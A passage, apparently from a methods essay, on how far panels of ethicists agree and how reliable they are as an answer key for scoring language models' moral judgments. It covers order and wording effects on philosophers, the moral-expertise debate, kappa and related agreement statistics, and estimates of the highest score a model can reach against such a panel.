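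Agreement depended on whether the patient was capable of making the decision. When the patient clearly was, the two sides disagreed or left the matter undecided in 5 of 17 cases. When the patient was not, or nobody could tell, this happened in 23 of 37. Nagao and colleagues think many cases went undecided because the teams had too little information. The teams saw only the request form and could not ask the client follow-up questions. Experts often decline to answer when they are allowed to, and a test that forces them to choose will hide this.

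The study does not measure how often consultants agree with one another. Each team sent a single reply, and the researchers did not have the e-mails in which its members had debated what to say. A team that was unanimous from the start would look the same as one that began with a 3-2 split. A tester who wants to measure agreement therefore has to collect each person's verdict before any discussion.

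Consultants' judgments may also vary by country. For *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2008), Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues gave one case about a patient with Alzheimer's disease to four experts, one physician and one ethicist each from the United States and Japan. All four wanted to help those involved reach a consensus, but the Americans and the Japanese differed in how they assessed the case and what they recommended. The Japanese experts tended to put the patient's best interests first, while the Americans started from the patient's preferences. With only two experts from each country, the difference may reflect the individuals as much as where they worked.

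### Disagreement about ethics, facts, law and paperwork

Research ethics committees, which decide whether a study on human beings may go ahead and what the researchers must change first, raise the same problem. A study that runs at several hospitals may need approval from several committees, all of which read the same protocol, or study plan. Their decisions often depend partly on something other than the moral question they appear to answer.

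Suppose five committees review a drug trial for people with dementia. One approves it. Another sends it back because the consent form is hard to read. A third says local law requires a guardian's signature, and a fourth believes the drug damages the liver more often than the researchers claim. The fifth thinks it is wrong to enroll people who cannot consent in a study that will not benefit them. Four of the five decline to approve the protocol as it stands, but only one has made a moral objection. If the others have no moral doubts, four of the five consider the trial ethical.

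A tester can prevent much of this confusion by writing the case carefully. If the case includes the risk of liver damage and the relevant law, panel members don't have to guess at either. The tester should also specify whether they are judging what is right or what is legal. Asking for reasons also helps, because a panel member who says "no, the dose is too high" may change their verdict once they learn that the dose is safe. If panel members still disagree when they all have the same information, the disagreement is more likely to be about ethics.

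There is also an argument that committees need not be consistent. A committee's job is to think carefully about the people who will take part in a study, and two committees can both do this well but reach opposite decisions because they weigh a small risk to patients against a benefit to science differently. Conditions also vary between hospitals, so a trial may be acceptable at one with an intensive care unit and too dangerous at one without. If every committee had to follow the others, none would be left to catch a danger the rest had missed.

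The main objection to inconsistency between committees is that it is unfair. Patients in the same trial deserve the same protection wherever they live, and a researcher's approval should not depend on who attended a meeting. This is a good reason to correct mistakes such as misreading a law or overlooking a side effect, which the argument for inconsistency does not justify anyway. The objection is less persuasive when committees have considered the same facts equally well, because making them agree would mean imposing one reasonable view on the rest.

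Panels of ethicists face the same issue, except that a committee has to either approve a study or stop it, while a tester can accept more than one reasonable answer.

### Physicians and language models on the same cases

The three recent studies below compared language models with groups of people who judged the same cases. Two were medical studies that used practicing physicians rather than clinical ethicists, so they are indirect evidence about an ethics panel. The third used everyday dilemmas.

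| Study | Judges | Cases | Kappa | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugu and colleagues | 5 physicians | 44 on patient autonomy | 0.77 | at least 88% |
| Chandak and colleagues | 25 physicians | 50 clinical dilemmas | 0.24 | at least 62% |
| *Moral Safety in LLMs* | 3 annotators | 100 everyday dilemmas | 0.32 to 0.36 | 66% to 68% |

The pairwise agreement figures for the physicians are minimums calculated from kappa. Two people choosing between two answers would agree at least half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.77 means the physicians' agreement was 77 percent of the way from chance to perfect. They therefore agreed at least 88 percent of the time.

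The gap between the two groups of physicians probably has more to do with the cases than with the physicians themselves. The cases in the Mugu study covered topics such as confidentiality, consent for children and refusal of treatment, and doctors learn rules about many of these. A surgeon who says that a nine-year-old's non-urgent operation must wait for a parent's consent may be reporting the law rather than making a difficult moral judgment.

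Chandak and colleagues, by contrast, set out to find cases without a settled answer. They wrote the cases so that there was no obvious third option and it was hard to postpone the decision. They also stated what the patient or the patient's representative wanted. The physicians answered online without seeing one another's choices. The published results give the spread of votes as entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With 25 voters, these figures can be turned back into votes:

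| Where the case falls among the 50 | Vote | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way from least to most divisive | 22-3 | 78% |
| Middle | 18-7 | 58% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 16-9 | 52% |

On about a quarter of the cases, two randomly chosen physicians agreed little more than half the time. But on another quarter, at least 22 of the 25 chose the same option, even though the researchers had selected the cases for having two reasonable answers. Case writers cannot reliably predict how much a case will divide people.

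Some of the disagreement over what to do may have been about which values were at stake, but a good part of it probably came from how the physicians weighed those values. They apparently had a roughly similar picture of what each choice involved. Eight physicians went back over the cases and marked whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect each of the four basic values of clinical ethics, such as autonomy and justice. Two physicians gave the same mark 59 percent of the time. In 83 percent of the disagreements, one physician marked the option as neutral and the other did not. Much more rarely, one marked it as promoting a value and the other as violating it.

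Chandak and colleagues also used the choices to estimate how much weight each physician and each of 12 models gave to the four values. Most models fell within the range of the physicians. A model within that range could still answer differently from the physicians, since people with similar priorities can disagree about a case. The estimates for individuals were uncertain. Fifty answers each were not enough to show that 14 of the 25 physicians favored any value over the others. A tester who wanted to recruit a balanced panel by measuring candidates' values would need to ask many more questions.

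The models in the Mugu study agreed with one another almost as well as the physicians did, with a kappa of 0.73. But before the team reworked the prompts, the models' kappa with the physicians' majority verdict was at most 0.32. The models evidently shared a way of answering that the physicians did not, though some of this may be an artifact, because the team counted a missing answer from a model as "no". Two groups can each agree closely among themselves and still differ widely from each other, so high agreement on one panel does not guarantee that a different panel would produce the same answer key.

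Other comparisons include no human verdicts. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* studied only the models' yes-or-no answers to 60 dilemmas, though three researchers labeled each dilemma's difficulty and the principles involved. Such a study can show that models differ from one another, but not which of them is closest to what ethicists think.

### Three annotators and 100 everyday dilemmas

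The dilemmas in *Moral Safety in LLMs* require no medical knowledge. In one, a teacher has seen a close friend and colleague bullying students and fears that reporting it will end the friendship. The three annotators chose between staying silent and reporting it, then read the consequences of each option and chose again. If the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse, a parent reports it and the school dismisses the teacher for negligence. If the teacher reports it, the school holds the colleague to account and the friendship ends.

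Reading the consequences hardly increased agreement among the three annotators. Kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.36, and the pairwise figures imply that the number of dilemmas on which all three gave the same answer rose from 49 to 52 out of 100. Uncertainty about what would happen next was apparently not the main reason they disagreed. All three pairs of annotators agreed at similar rates, so the low agreement was not due to one unusual person.

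The paper describes these people only as human annotators, not as ethicists. Their kappa was higher than the 25 physicians', but some of the everyday dilemmas, such as the one about the bullying teacher, have a fairly obvious answer, so the higher kappa does not mean they are better judges. To learn whether training in ethics makes people agree more, researchers would have to give both groups the same cases.

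### Moral philosophers

Few studies have directly measured how often moral philosophers agree about the same detailed cases. The trolley questions in the PhilPapers survey come closest, because more than a thousand philosophers answered them. But those cases are a sentence or two long, many readers already know the standard arguments about them, and most respondents were not specialists in ethics. The experts who worked on MoReBench wrote criteria for good reasoning, which is a different task from voting on what to do.

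A tester cannot assume that any of these figures will apply to another panel. The consultants' 93 percent, the physicians' kappa of 0.77 and their colleagues' 0.24 all come from people with relevant experience, and the differences seem to depend largely on the cases. Agreement among a panel of moral philosophers could fall anywhere in that range, and the only way to find out is to have them judge the actual test cases.

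## Whether an ethicist's own judgment is steady and better than a layperson's

When five ethicists split 3-2 on a case, they may hold different views about it. Some may also have given an answer they would not give next week, or would not have given if the cases had come in a different order. Asking the same people again can reduce this instability, but it cannot remove disagreement between them.

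Suppose every ethicist has a settled view of a case but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. If the tester asks each ethicist three times and keeps the more frequent answer, that answer matches the settled view about 97 percent of the time, because few people slip twice in three attempts. The table shows the effect on pairwise agreement.

| Settled views | Asked once | Most frequent of three answers | If nobody ever slipped |
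|---|---|---|---|
| All ethicists share one view | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Ethicists divide 60 to 40 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Asking ethicists the same questions in three rounds brings them close to unanimity if they share a view, but makes almost no difference if their settled views conflict. The rounds also need to be far enough apart that people don't just repeat the answers they remember giving.

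The calculation assumes that people make errors at random. If every panel member reads the cases in the same order, and that order makes people judge one case more harshly, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. Repetition and a larger panel will not correct this, so the tester has to vary the order between members.

### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether the order of cases affects how professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics judge them. One pair of cases was the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Another pair compared a drunk driver who does no harm with one who kills somebody, and a third compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to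 extremely bad.

The researchers then counted how often people gave both trolley cases the same rating:

| Group | Same rating, switch case first | Same rating, footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

People who see the footbridge case first tend to condemn pushing the man, and then judge turning the switch more harshly than they otherwise would. People who see the switch case first tend to accept turning the switch and still condemn the push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a general pattern in which order changes people's judgment of an action only if they would normally accept it and it comes straight after one they reject.

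*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015) broadly confirmed the pattern in a larger experiment. The participants were 921 academics from other fields and 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialized in ethics. Everyone judged the switch case. Half also judged a version of the footbridge case, and the other half judged one in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are worse, the average rating for turning the switch was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for pushing the victim changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2, so order can also slightly affect judgments of normally unacceptable actions.

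Ethics specialists were no steadier than other philosophers. When the switch case came first, 26 percent of the specialists gave both cases the same rating, compared with 56 percent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The order effect was larger among the specialists, but that difference could be due to chance, especially since Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons. Their result counts against the idea that specialization protects against order effects, but it doesn't show that specialization makes them worse.

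These percentages overstate how often a panel's verdicts would change. Someone who rates the switch 3 in one order and 4 in the other has changed a rating but might answer "permissible" both times. Verdicts are most likely to change in cases near the borderline between permissible and wrong, where a small shift in opinion can reverse them.

Participants may also have learned something from the first case. A person who has just considered pushing a man off a bridge might notice a problem with flipping the switch, and changing one's mind for that reason is not a mistake. This explanation is less plausible for philosophers who have taught the trolley problem for years. A tester can allow for such learning by letting panel members read all the cases before they judge any.

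### Reflection and familiarity

Half the participants in the 2015 experiment were told to think about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the other participants.

Thinking for longer changed participants' answers. Those told to do so gave both trolley cases the same rating 39 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who were not. But the order of the cases affected their ratings as much as it affected the other group's. The experiment was large enough that the researchers would very probably have detected even a fairly small reduction in this effect.

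Of the philosophers, 77 percent already knew about the trolley problem and the related theory, 20 percent considered themselves experts on it, and 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the remaining philosophers. A tester therefore can't find steady judges by asking ethicists whether their views are stable, and would have to test the ethicists' stability directly.

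Neither experiment directly tested whether individual philosophers would give the same answers if asked again, because the researchers compared different groups who saw the cases in different orders. The results show that order affects a group's judgments, but they do not identify whose answers would change, and many of the philosophers may have been perfectly steady.

### Principles that follow the verdict

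The order of the cases may also affect which principles philosophers accept. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. It would explain why one may turn the switch but not push the man, because pushing him uses his body to stop the trolley, while the death on the side track is a side effect of turning the switch.

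In the 2012 experiment, 62 percent of philosophers who saw the switch case first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the footbridge case first. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that when the order of the drunk-driving cases pushed people in the same direction, the gap grew to 70 percent versus 28 percent for all philosophers, and 62 percent versus 29 percent for those with a doctorate and a background in ethics. He and Cushman suspected that the order of the cases had influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that these philosophers had then chosen a principle to justify their verdicts.

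This result did not replicate in 2015, when 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62 percent after seeing it second. The new experiment differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers who did not already know about this research took part under conditions close to the original, too few to rule out the earlier effect. The evidence that order affects verdicts is much stronger than the evidence that it affects principles.

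### The wording of the cases

Philosophers' choices can depend even more on how a case's outcomes are worded. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a problem, based on one by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people each program would save, and others read the same outcomes described as numbers of deaths.

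Combined with a similar problem about a nuclear accident, the results were:

| Group | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Because the researchers assigned the wordings at random, the 47-point gap implies that at least about half the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. Neither reflection nor knowing about the effect in advance reduced it.

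If a tester gave each wording to half the panel and combined the votes, about 56 percent would choose the gamble. Another panel would probably produce a similar figure, but the case would look almost evenly divided even though each wording produces a clear majority for a different option. Varying the wording stops one version from deciding the verdict, but it does not show what the ethicists would think if neither version influenced them.

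There are two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. On average, both programs save 200 people, so some philosophers may have thought them equally good and let the wording tip a choice they had to make anyway. People may be harder to sway when they think one answer is clearly right. Participants may also have taken "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because the wording should then have had the same effect when people saw a second problem, but their answers moved toward the one they had given to the first.

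Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, compared expert moral philosophers with laypeople on five known biases. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise to divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Participants rated how much they agreed that he should do so. The statement mentioned the five people he would save for some participants and the fisherman he would kill for others.

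Together, the five manipulations affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The certain-or-risky choice had the strongest single effect and was the only manipulation that clearly affected the ethicists. The "saved" or "killed" wording of the shark case had a clear effect only on the laypeople.

Horvath and Wiegmann think the ethicists had a real advantage in the shark case, but the evidence is thin. Finding a clear effect in one group and none in the other does not establish that the groups differ, and Wiegmann acknowledged in an online discussion that the effect on laypeople would not be statistically significant after a correction for testing several biases at once. He would still bet that the result would replicate. Even if he is right, nobody could have predicted which of the five biases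 the ethicists would resist.

The options included in a case can also affect how people judge it. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* tested laypeople and moral philosophers on a version of the footbridge case. Participants rated pushing more favorably when the case included further options that should have made no difference. A tester who adds a third choice to make a case more realistic may therefore change the panel's opinion of the original two.

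### Judging oneself and judging others

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, examined whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. In one case, a captain is about to shoot 20 villagers but offers to release the others if a visitor kills one of them. The researchers asked 40 students and 62 philosophers whether the visitor was morally obligated to accept. In some versions the visitor was "you" and in others a man called Jim. They also gave 49 philosophers the switch case and compared their answers with those of students in an earlier study.

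| Question | Students, "you" | Students, another person | Philosophers, "you" | Philosophers, another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the visitor kill one villager? | 19% yes | 53% yes | 36% yes | 9% yes |
| May the bystander turn the switch? | 65% yes | 90% yes | 89% yes | 64% yes |

Changing "you" to another person shifted philosophers' and students' judgments in opposite directions. If the result is genuine, philosophers' intuitions differ from students' but are no steadier.

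The effect of saying "you" rather than naming another person may not be real. Each version had only about 25 to 30 philosophers, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages considerably. Tobia, Stich and another colleague found the effect again in a further study, which also suggested that a clean smell in the room could influence philosophers' judgments. But Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either ethicists or laypeople, and they mention another failed attempt to replicate it. Their study was also better able to detect an effect. A tester therefore has much more reason to worry about the order of the cases and the description of outcomes than about whether a case says "you" or "Jim".

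### The dispute over moral expertise

An ethicist's judgment could be unsteady and still be better than most people's. In his 1972 article *Moral Experts*, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that training and time give ethicists an advantage. He thought someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and can spend working hours collecting facts and thinking about them, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without that training or time.

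Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* discusses a related argument that philosophers probably have expert intuitions because experts in other fields do. The argument does not require identifying the skill that makes philosophers better. Its weakness is that moral philosophers lack the quick feedback that chess players and weather forecasters get, and may defend the same mistake for 40 years without any event exposing it.

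The experiments weaken the claim that ethicists have better immediate intuitions, but they hardly test Singer's. Singer had in mind days or weeks of work on a problem, whereas most participants spent less than 98 seconds on a trolley problem and had no facts to gather or colleagues to consult. If Singer is right, ethicists are a better standard than laypeople, provided the tester gives them time to investigate each case. A panel that works through 100 cases in an afternoon would lose much of that advantage.

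The philosopher Sarah McGrath has raised the more basic difficulty that we have no independent way to check answers to controversial moral questions. We would normally judge which ethicists are reliable by comparing their verdicts with our own, but that assumes ours are correct. Tobia and colleagues add that most of the methods philosophers favor for testing moral claims themselves rely on moral intuitions.

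The two descriptions of the disease problem in the wording experiment have the same outcomes, so if one program is the right choice, it is right under both. Averaged over the two wordings, 55.5 percent of philosophers and 63 percent of other academics chose the gamble. Philosophers therefore did worse if the gamble is right, but better, by 44.5 percent to 37, if the certain option is right. Neither group can have been very reliable on this problem, but we cannot tell which was more reliable unless we already know the right answer.

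McGrath's argument implies that testers will struggle to establish ethicists' expertise, not that ethicists lack it. The tester would therefore need another reason for choosing ethicists over nurses or a random sample of the public. Public trust may not be that reason, because a panel chosen for its doctorates may have less authority with the public than the tester expects. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that laypeople associate moral expertise with good character and concern for others, and consider formal education less important for it than for other kinds of expertise. In another experiment, lay raters judged philosophers' answers to be no better than laypeople's.

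Defenders of moral expertise can reply that it lies in argument rather than intuition. On this view, an ethicist's first reaction to a case may be no better than anyone else's, but the ethicist is better at spotting contradictions, drawing relevant distinctions and noticing when a principle would have unacceptable consequences in other cases. Other people can check some of this work without agreeing on the verdict. If someone says all killing is wrong but defends killing in war, anyone can see that the position needs revision.

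There is some evidence that philosophers reason better than laypeople. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence, and another in which philosophers did better on short mathematical problems that have a tempting wrong answer. But skill in argument can also help people defend a verdict they reached for bad reasons, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected after their first experiment.

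If ethicists' expertise lies in argument, a tester who collects only their verdicts leaves out what they do best. The panel's reasons would deserve more weight than its votes, and each member should have a chance to answer the others' objections. The tester could record each member's verdict before and after the discussion. If someone changes their mind, the tester can ask which argument persuaded them and check whether the model took it into account.

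## Measuring panel agreement and the highest score it allows

A tester can use the panel's votes on the test cases alone to measure how far the members agree beyond what chance would produce. The tester can also estimate how often the majority verdict is right, and therefore the ceiling, which is the highest score that a model with perfect judgment could expect. This estimate also requires assumptions about why ethicists disagree, some of which are doubtful in ethics.

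### Kappa and its relatives

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two ethicists each answer "permissible" nine times out of ten, regardless of the case. Both will say "permissible" on 81 percent of cases and "wrong" on 1 percent, so they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa applies to two judges. Its formula is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. If two ethicists agreed on 91 percent of cases and chance agreement were 82 percent, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.50. A negative kappa means they agreed less often than chance would predict.

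Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a larger panel and requires the same number of votes on every case. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) sets out the calculation. Pₒ becomes the average agreement between pairs of raters, and Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of all the votes. The table below gives made-up votes by five ethicists on two sets of six cases, with the votes for "permissible" first.

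| Case | Set A | Set B | Agreeing pairs in either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5-0 | 5-0 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 0-5 | 5-0 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 4-1 | 4-1 | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | 1-4 | 4-1 | 6 of 10 |
| 5 | 3-2 | 3-2 | 4 of 10 |
| 6 | 2-3 | 3-2 | 4 of 10 |

In both sets, 40 of the 60 pairs agree, so Pₒ is 0.67. In set A, half of the 30 votes are for "permissible", so Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.33. In set B, 24 of the 30 votes are for "permissible", so Pₑ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa is −0.04.

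The ethicists are equally divided in sets A and B, but the majority verdict in set B is always "permissible". A model that answered "permissible" to everything would match the majority on all six cases in set B but only three in set A. A low kappa can therefore indicate a problem with the choice of cases, and writing more cases in which the action is wrong may fix it.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed share of disagreeing pairs and Dₑ is the share expected if the votes were shuffled among the cases. For set A, Dₒ is 0.33 and Dₑ is 0.52, so alpha is 0.36. For set B, alpha is −0.01. Alpha is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa here because it corrects for the small number of votes, and the difference disappears as the number of votes grows.

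Alpha has two practical advantages for an ethics panel, both of which James (2026) describes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. It still works when some members skip cases, and it can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. For example, a tester could count a split between "always permissible" and "usually permissible" as minor, and a split between "always permissible" and "never permissible" as major.

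### High agreement with a kappa of zero

Kappa can be zero even when two people agree almost all the time. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether small changes to a dilemma would alter models' verdicts. They had a language model rewrite posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Two reviewers then checked 100 of the rewritten posts, partly to see whether each rewrite had changed the feature it was supposed to change. One reviewer answered yes every time and the other answered yes 98 times, so they agreed on 98 percent of the posts, but their kappa was 0.00.

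The agreement expected by chance was 1.00 × 0.98 + 0.00 × 0.02 = 0.98, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa's numerator was 0. Kappa would also have been 0 if the other reviewer had answered yes to only 50 posts, because observed and expected agreement are equal when one reviewer always gives the same answer. On another question, both reviewers answered yes to all 100 posts, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

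Alpha for the 98 percent question was −0.01, which differs slightly from Cohen's kappa, although James describes the two as mathematically equivalent for two judges with no missing votes.

These reviewers were checking the quality of a text, not judging anyone's conduct. In the same study, two people sorted models' replies to the dilemmas into five categories, mostly by whom the reply blamed. They agreed on only 67.8 percent of 59 replies, but their kappa was 0.59. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would have been about 22 percent with five categories in regular use.

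*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives similar examples with two judges and two answers. When the judges agreed on 85 percent of cases, kappa was 0.70 if the answers were about equally common and 0.32 if one dominated. In a more lopsided example, 90 percent agreement gave a kappa of −0.05. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem becomes noticeable once one answer applies to more than about 60 percent of cases, which could easily happen on an ethics test.

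Kappa can also be higher when judges differ more in how often they say yes. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, the judges agreed on 60 percent of cases. Kappa was 0.13 when one judge said yes 60 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, but 0.26 when the rates were 60 and 30 percent. The second pair scored higher because they would have agreed less often by chance.

Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to lopsided answers. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted benchmark questions into two categories. For one language, their pairwise agreement averaged 89 percent, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero, while AC1 was 0.88. However, AC1 also changes between the two sets of votes in the table above, rising from 0.33 in set A to 0.51 in set B, while kappa falls.

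A tester should report pairwise agreement, kappa and the share of votes for each verdict, because no single figure is enough. Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" add little. James notes that researchers do not all accept the usual thresholds for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1.

### From agreement to accuracy

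Pairwise agreement is more useful than kappa for calculating the ceiling. The simplest calculation assumes that every case has two possible answers, one of which is right, that each ethicist is right with the same probability p on every case, and that ethicists err independently.

Two ethicists then agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Pairwise agreement is therefore

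A = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If A is 0.68, for example, 2A − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and p is 0.8. But the equation also has the solution p = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2, which here is 0.2. Ethicists who are right 80 percent of the time agree with one another exactly as often as ethicists who are wrong 80 percent of the time, so the tester cannot tell from agreement alone which kind of panel they have recruited. Using the higher solution assumes that ethicists are right more than half the time.

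A third possible verdict solves this problem only if people's mistakes are scattered. If mistaken ethicists split evenly between the two wrong answers, they will often disagree with one another, so a panel that is usually wrong can't reach high agreement, and only one solution remains above 50 percent agreement. But a panel whose members all make the same mistake will agree just as well with three options as with two.

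*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a limit that needs weaker assumptions. If one ethicist being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, both will be right at least p² of the time. If each question has one right answer, they agree whenever both are right, so p² cannot be greater than A, and p cannot be greater than √A. With pairwise agreement of 58 percent, the average member of a large panel is right at most 76 percent of the time. For a panel of five the strict limit is 81 percent, because the formula also counts each member as agreeing with themselves. These are upper limits, and the ethicists' actual accuracy could be much lower.

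### The ceiling for a five-member panel

If the assumptions hold, p determines how often the majority of five ethicists is right. A majority needs three, four or five correct votes, so the probability is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

A model with perfect judgment matches the answer key exactly when the key is right, so its expected score is the probability that the key is right. An ethicist outside the panel matches the key when both are right or both are wrong.

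| Each ethicist right (p) | Pairwise agreement (A) | Key right, and perfect model's expected score | Outside ethicist's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| 80% | 68% | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| 90% | 82% | 99.1% | 89.3% |

A score of 80 percent is close to the highest a model can get against the panel that agreed least, but well below the highest it can get against either of the other two. Readers cannot tell which is the case unless the tester also publishes how much the panel's members agreed with each other.

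The outside ethicist's score is the fair comparison for a model, because a panel member's own vote counts toward the key. With p at 70 percent, a panel member matches the key 74.6 percent of the time, 11 points more than an equally good colleague who did not vote.

If the lower solution for p is the true one, the ceiling is much lower. When ethicists are right only 30 percent of the time, pairwise agreement is still 58 percent, but the key is right only 16.3 percent of the time, so a perfect model's expected score is also 16.3 percent.

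Adding members raises the highest possible score if p is above one-half. When p is 70 percent, the highest possible score is about 90 percent for a panel of nine and 95 percent for a panel of 15.

Even when every assumption holds, a moderate number of cases gives only a rough estimate of the highest possible score. If five ethicists who are each right 70 percent of the time judge 100 cases, the measured agreement will usually fall between 54 and 62 percent because of random variation. The formula would then give a highest possible score of about 75 to 89 percent. A tester should report that range along with the 83.7 percent figure.

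The estimated ceiling, or highest achievable score, can also depend on the estimation method. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied programs that label the emotion in a text, using data with about 3.4 annotators per text. Depending on the method, the estimated share of a program's errors that no improvement could remove ranged from 38 to 103 percent. The highest figure cannot be literally true, because it would mean that the program had already beaten the ceiling. Inoshita recommends using separate groups of annotators to estimate the ceiling and to score the program, so that the same accidental votes do not affect both.

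### Why agreement itself is not the ceiling

The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates the highest score a program can reach. The idea is intuitive, because it seems odd to expect a machine to agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can score. Two simulated annotators each gave yes-or-no labels to half of 1,000 training examples, with some randomness in their answers. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on those labels, then had the model and both annotators label the same 100 new examples. They repeated this procedure 100 times. On average, the annotators' kappa with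 each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35.

The ceiling calculation leads us to expect this. When two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.16 corresponds to pairwise agreement of 58 percent, as in the first row of the table. Two ethicists in that row disagree whenever exactly one of them makes a mistake. A perfect model makes none, so it disagrees with an ethicist only when the ethicist is wrong, and agrees 70 percent of the time. It agrees 83.7 percent of the time with the majority of five, which is wrong less often than any one member. The simulated model's kappa of 0.35 corresponds to agreement of about 67 or 68 percent, just below a perfect model's 70 percent agreement with one ethicist.

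In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different standards, making them more consistent, hiding relevant information from the model and sometimes making the model's answers random too. The model scored higher than the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked some information the annotators used, and in seven of them its answers were also random. Richie and colleagues suggest that older programs usually fell short of human agreement because they missed much of what people could see, which made agreement look like a limit.

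Differences between the annotators' standards made it easier for the model to agree with each annotator more often than they agreed with each other. If one annotator said yes more readily than the other, the model learned a standard in between. A model trained on ethicists' verdicts might score well in the same way, by learning a compromise between their views that need not be correct.

A model could also exceed the ceiling in the table by learning to predict the panel's mistakes, which could let it score higher than a model with perfect judgment. Richie and colleagues found that low agreement still predicts low scores, but a model that scores above the panel's pairwise agreement has not necessarily done anything unusual.

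### How errors in the key hide an improvement

An imperfect key lowers scores and narrows the gap between good and bad models' scores. If the key is right with probability q and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a model that is right with probability m has an expected score of mq + (1 − m)(1 − q). Each point of true accuracy therefore adds only 2q − 1 points to the score. With p at 70 percent, q is 0.837 and 2q − 1 is about 0.67, so about a third of any improvement in accuracy doesn't show up in the score.

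Suppose a student is truly right on 80 percent of cases and its generator on 75 percent. The table shows their expected scores and how many cases each model would need to answer for an unpaired test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of cases.

| Answer key | Student's score | Generator's score | Gap in points | Cases per model |
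|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 | about 1,100 |
| Five ethicists, each right 90% of the time | 79.5% | 74.6% | 4.9 | about 1,150 |
| Five ethicists, each right 80% of the time | 76.5% | 72.1% | 4.4 | about 1,500 |
| Five ethicists, each right 70% of the time | 70.2% | 66.8% | 3.4 | about 3,000 |

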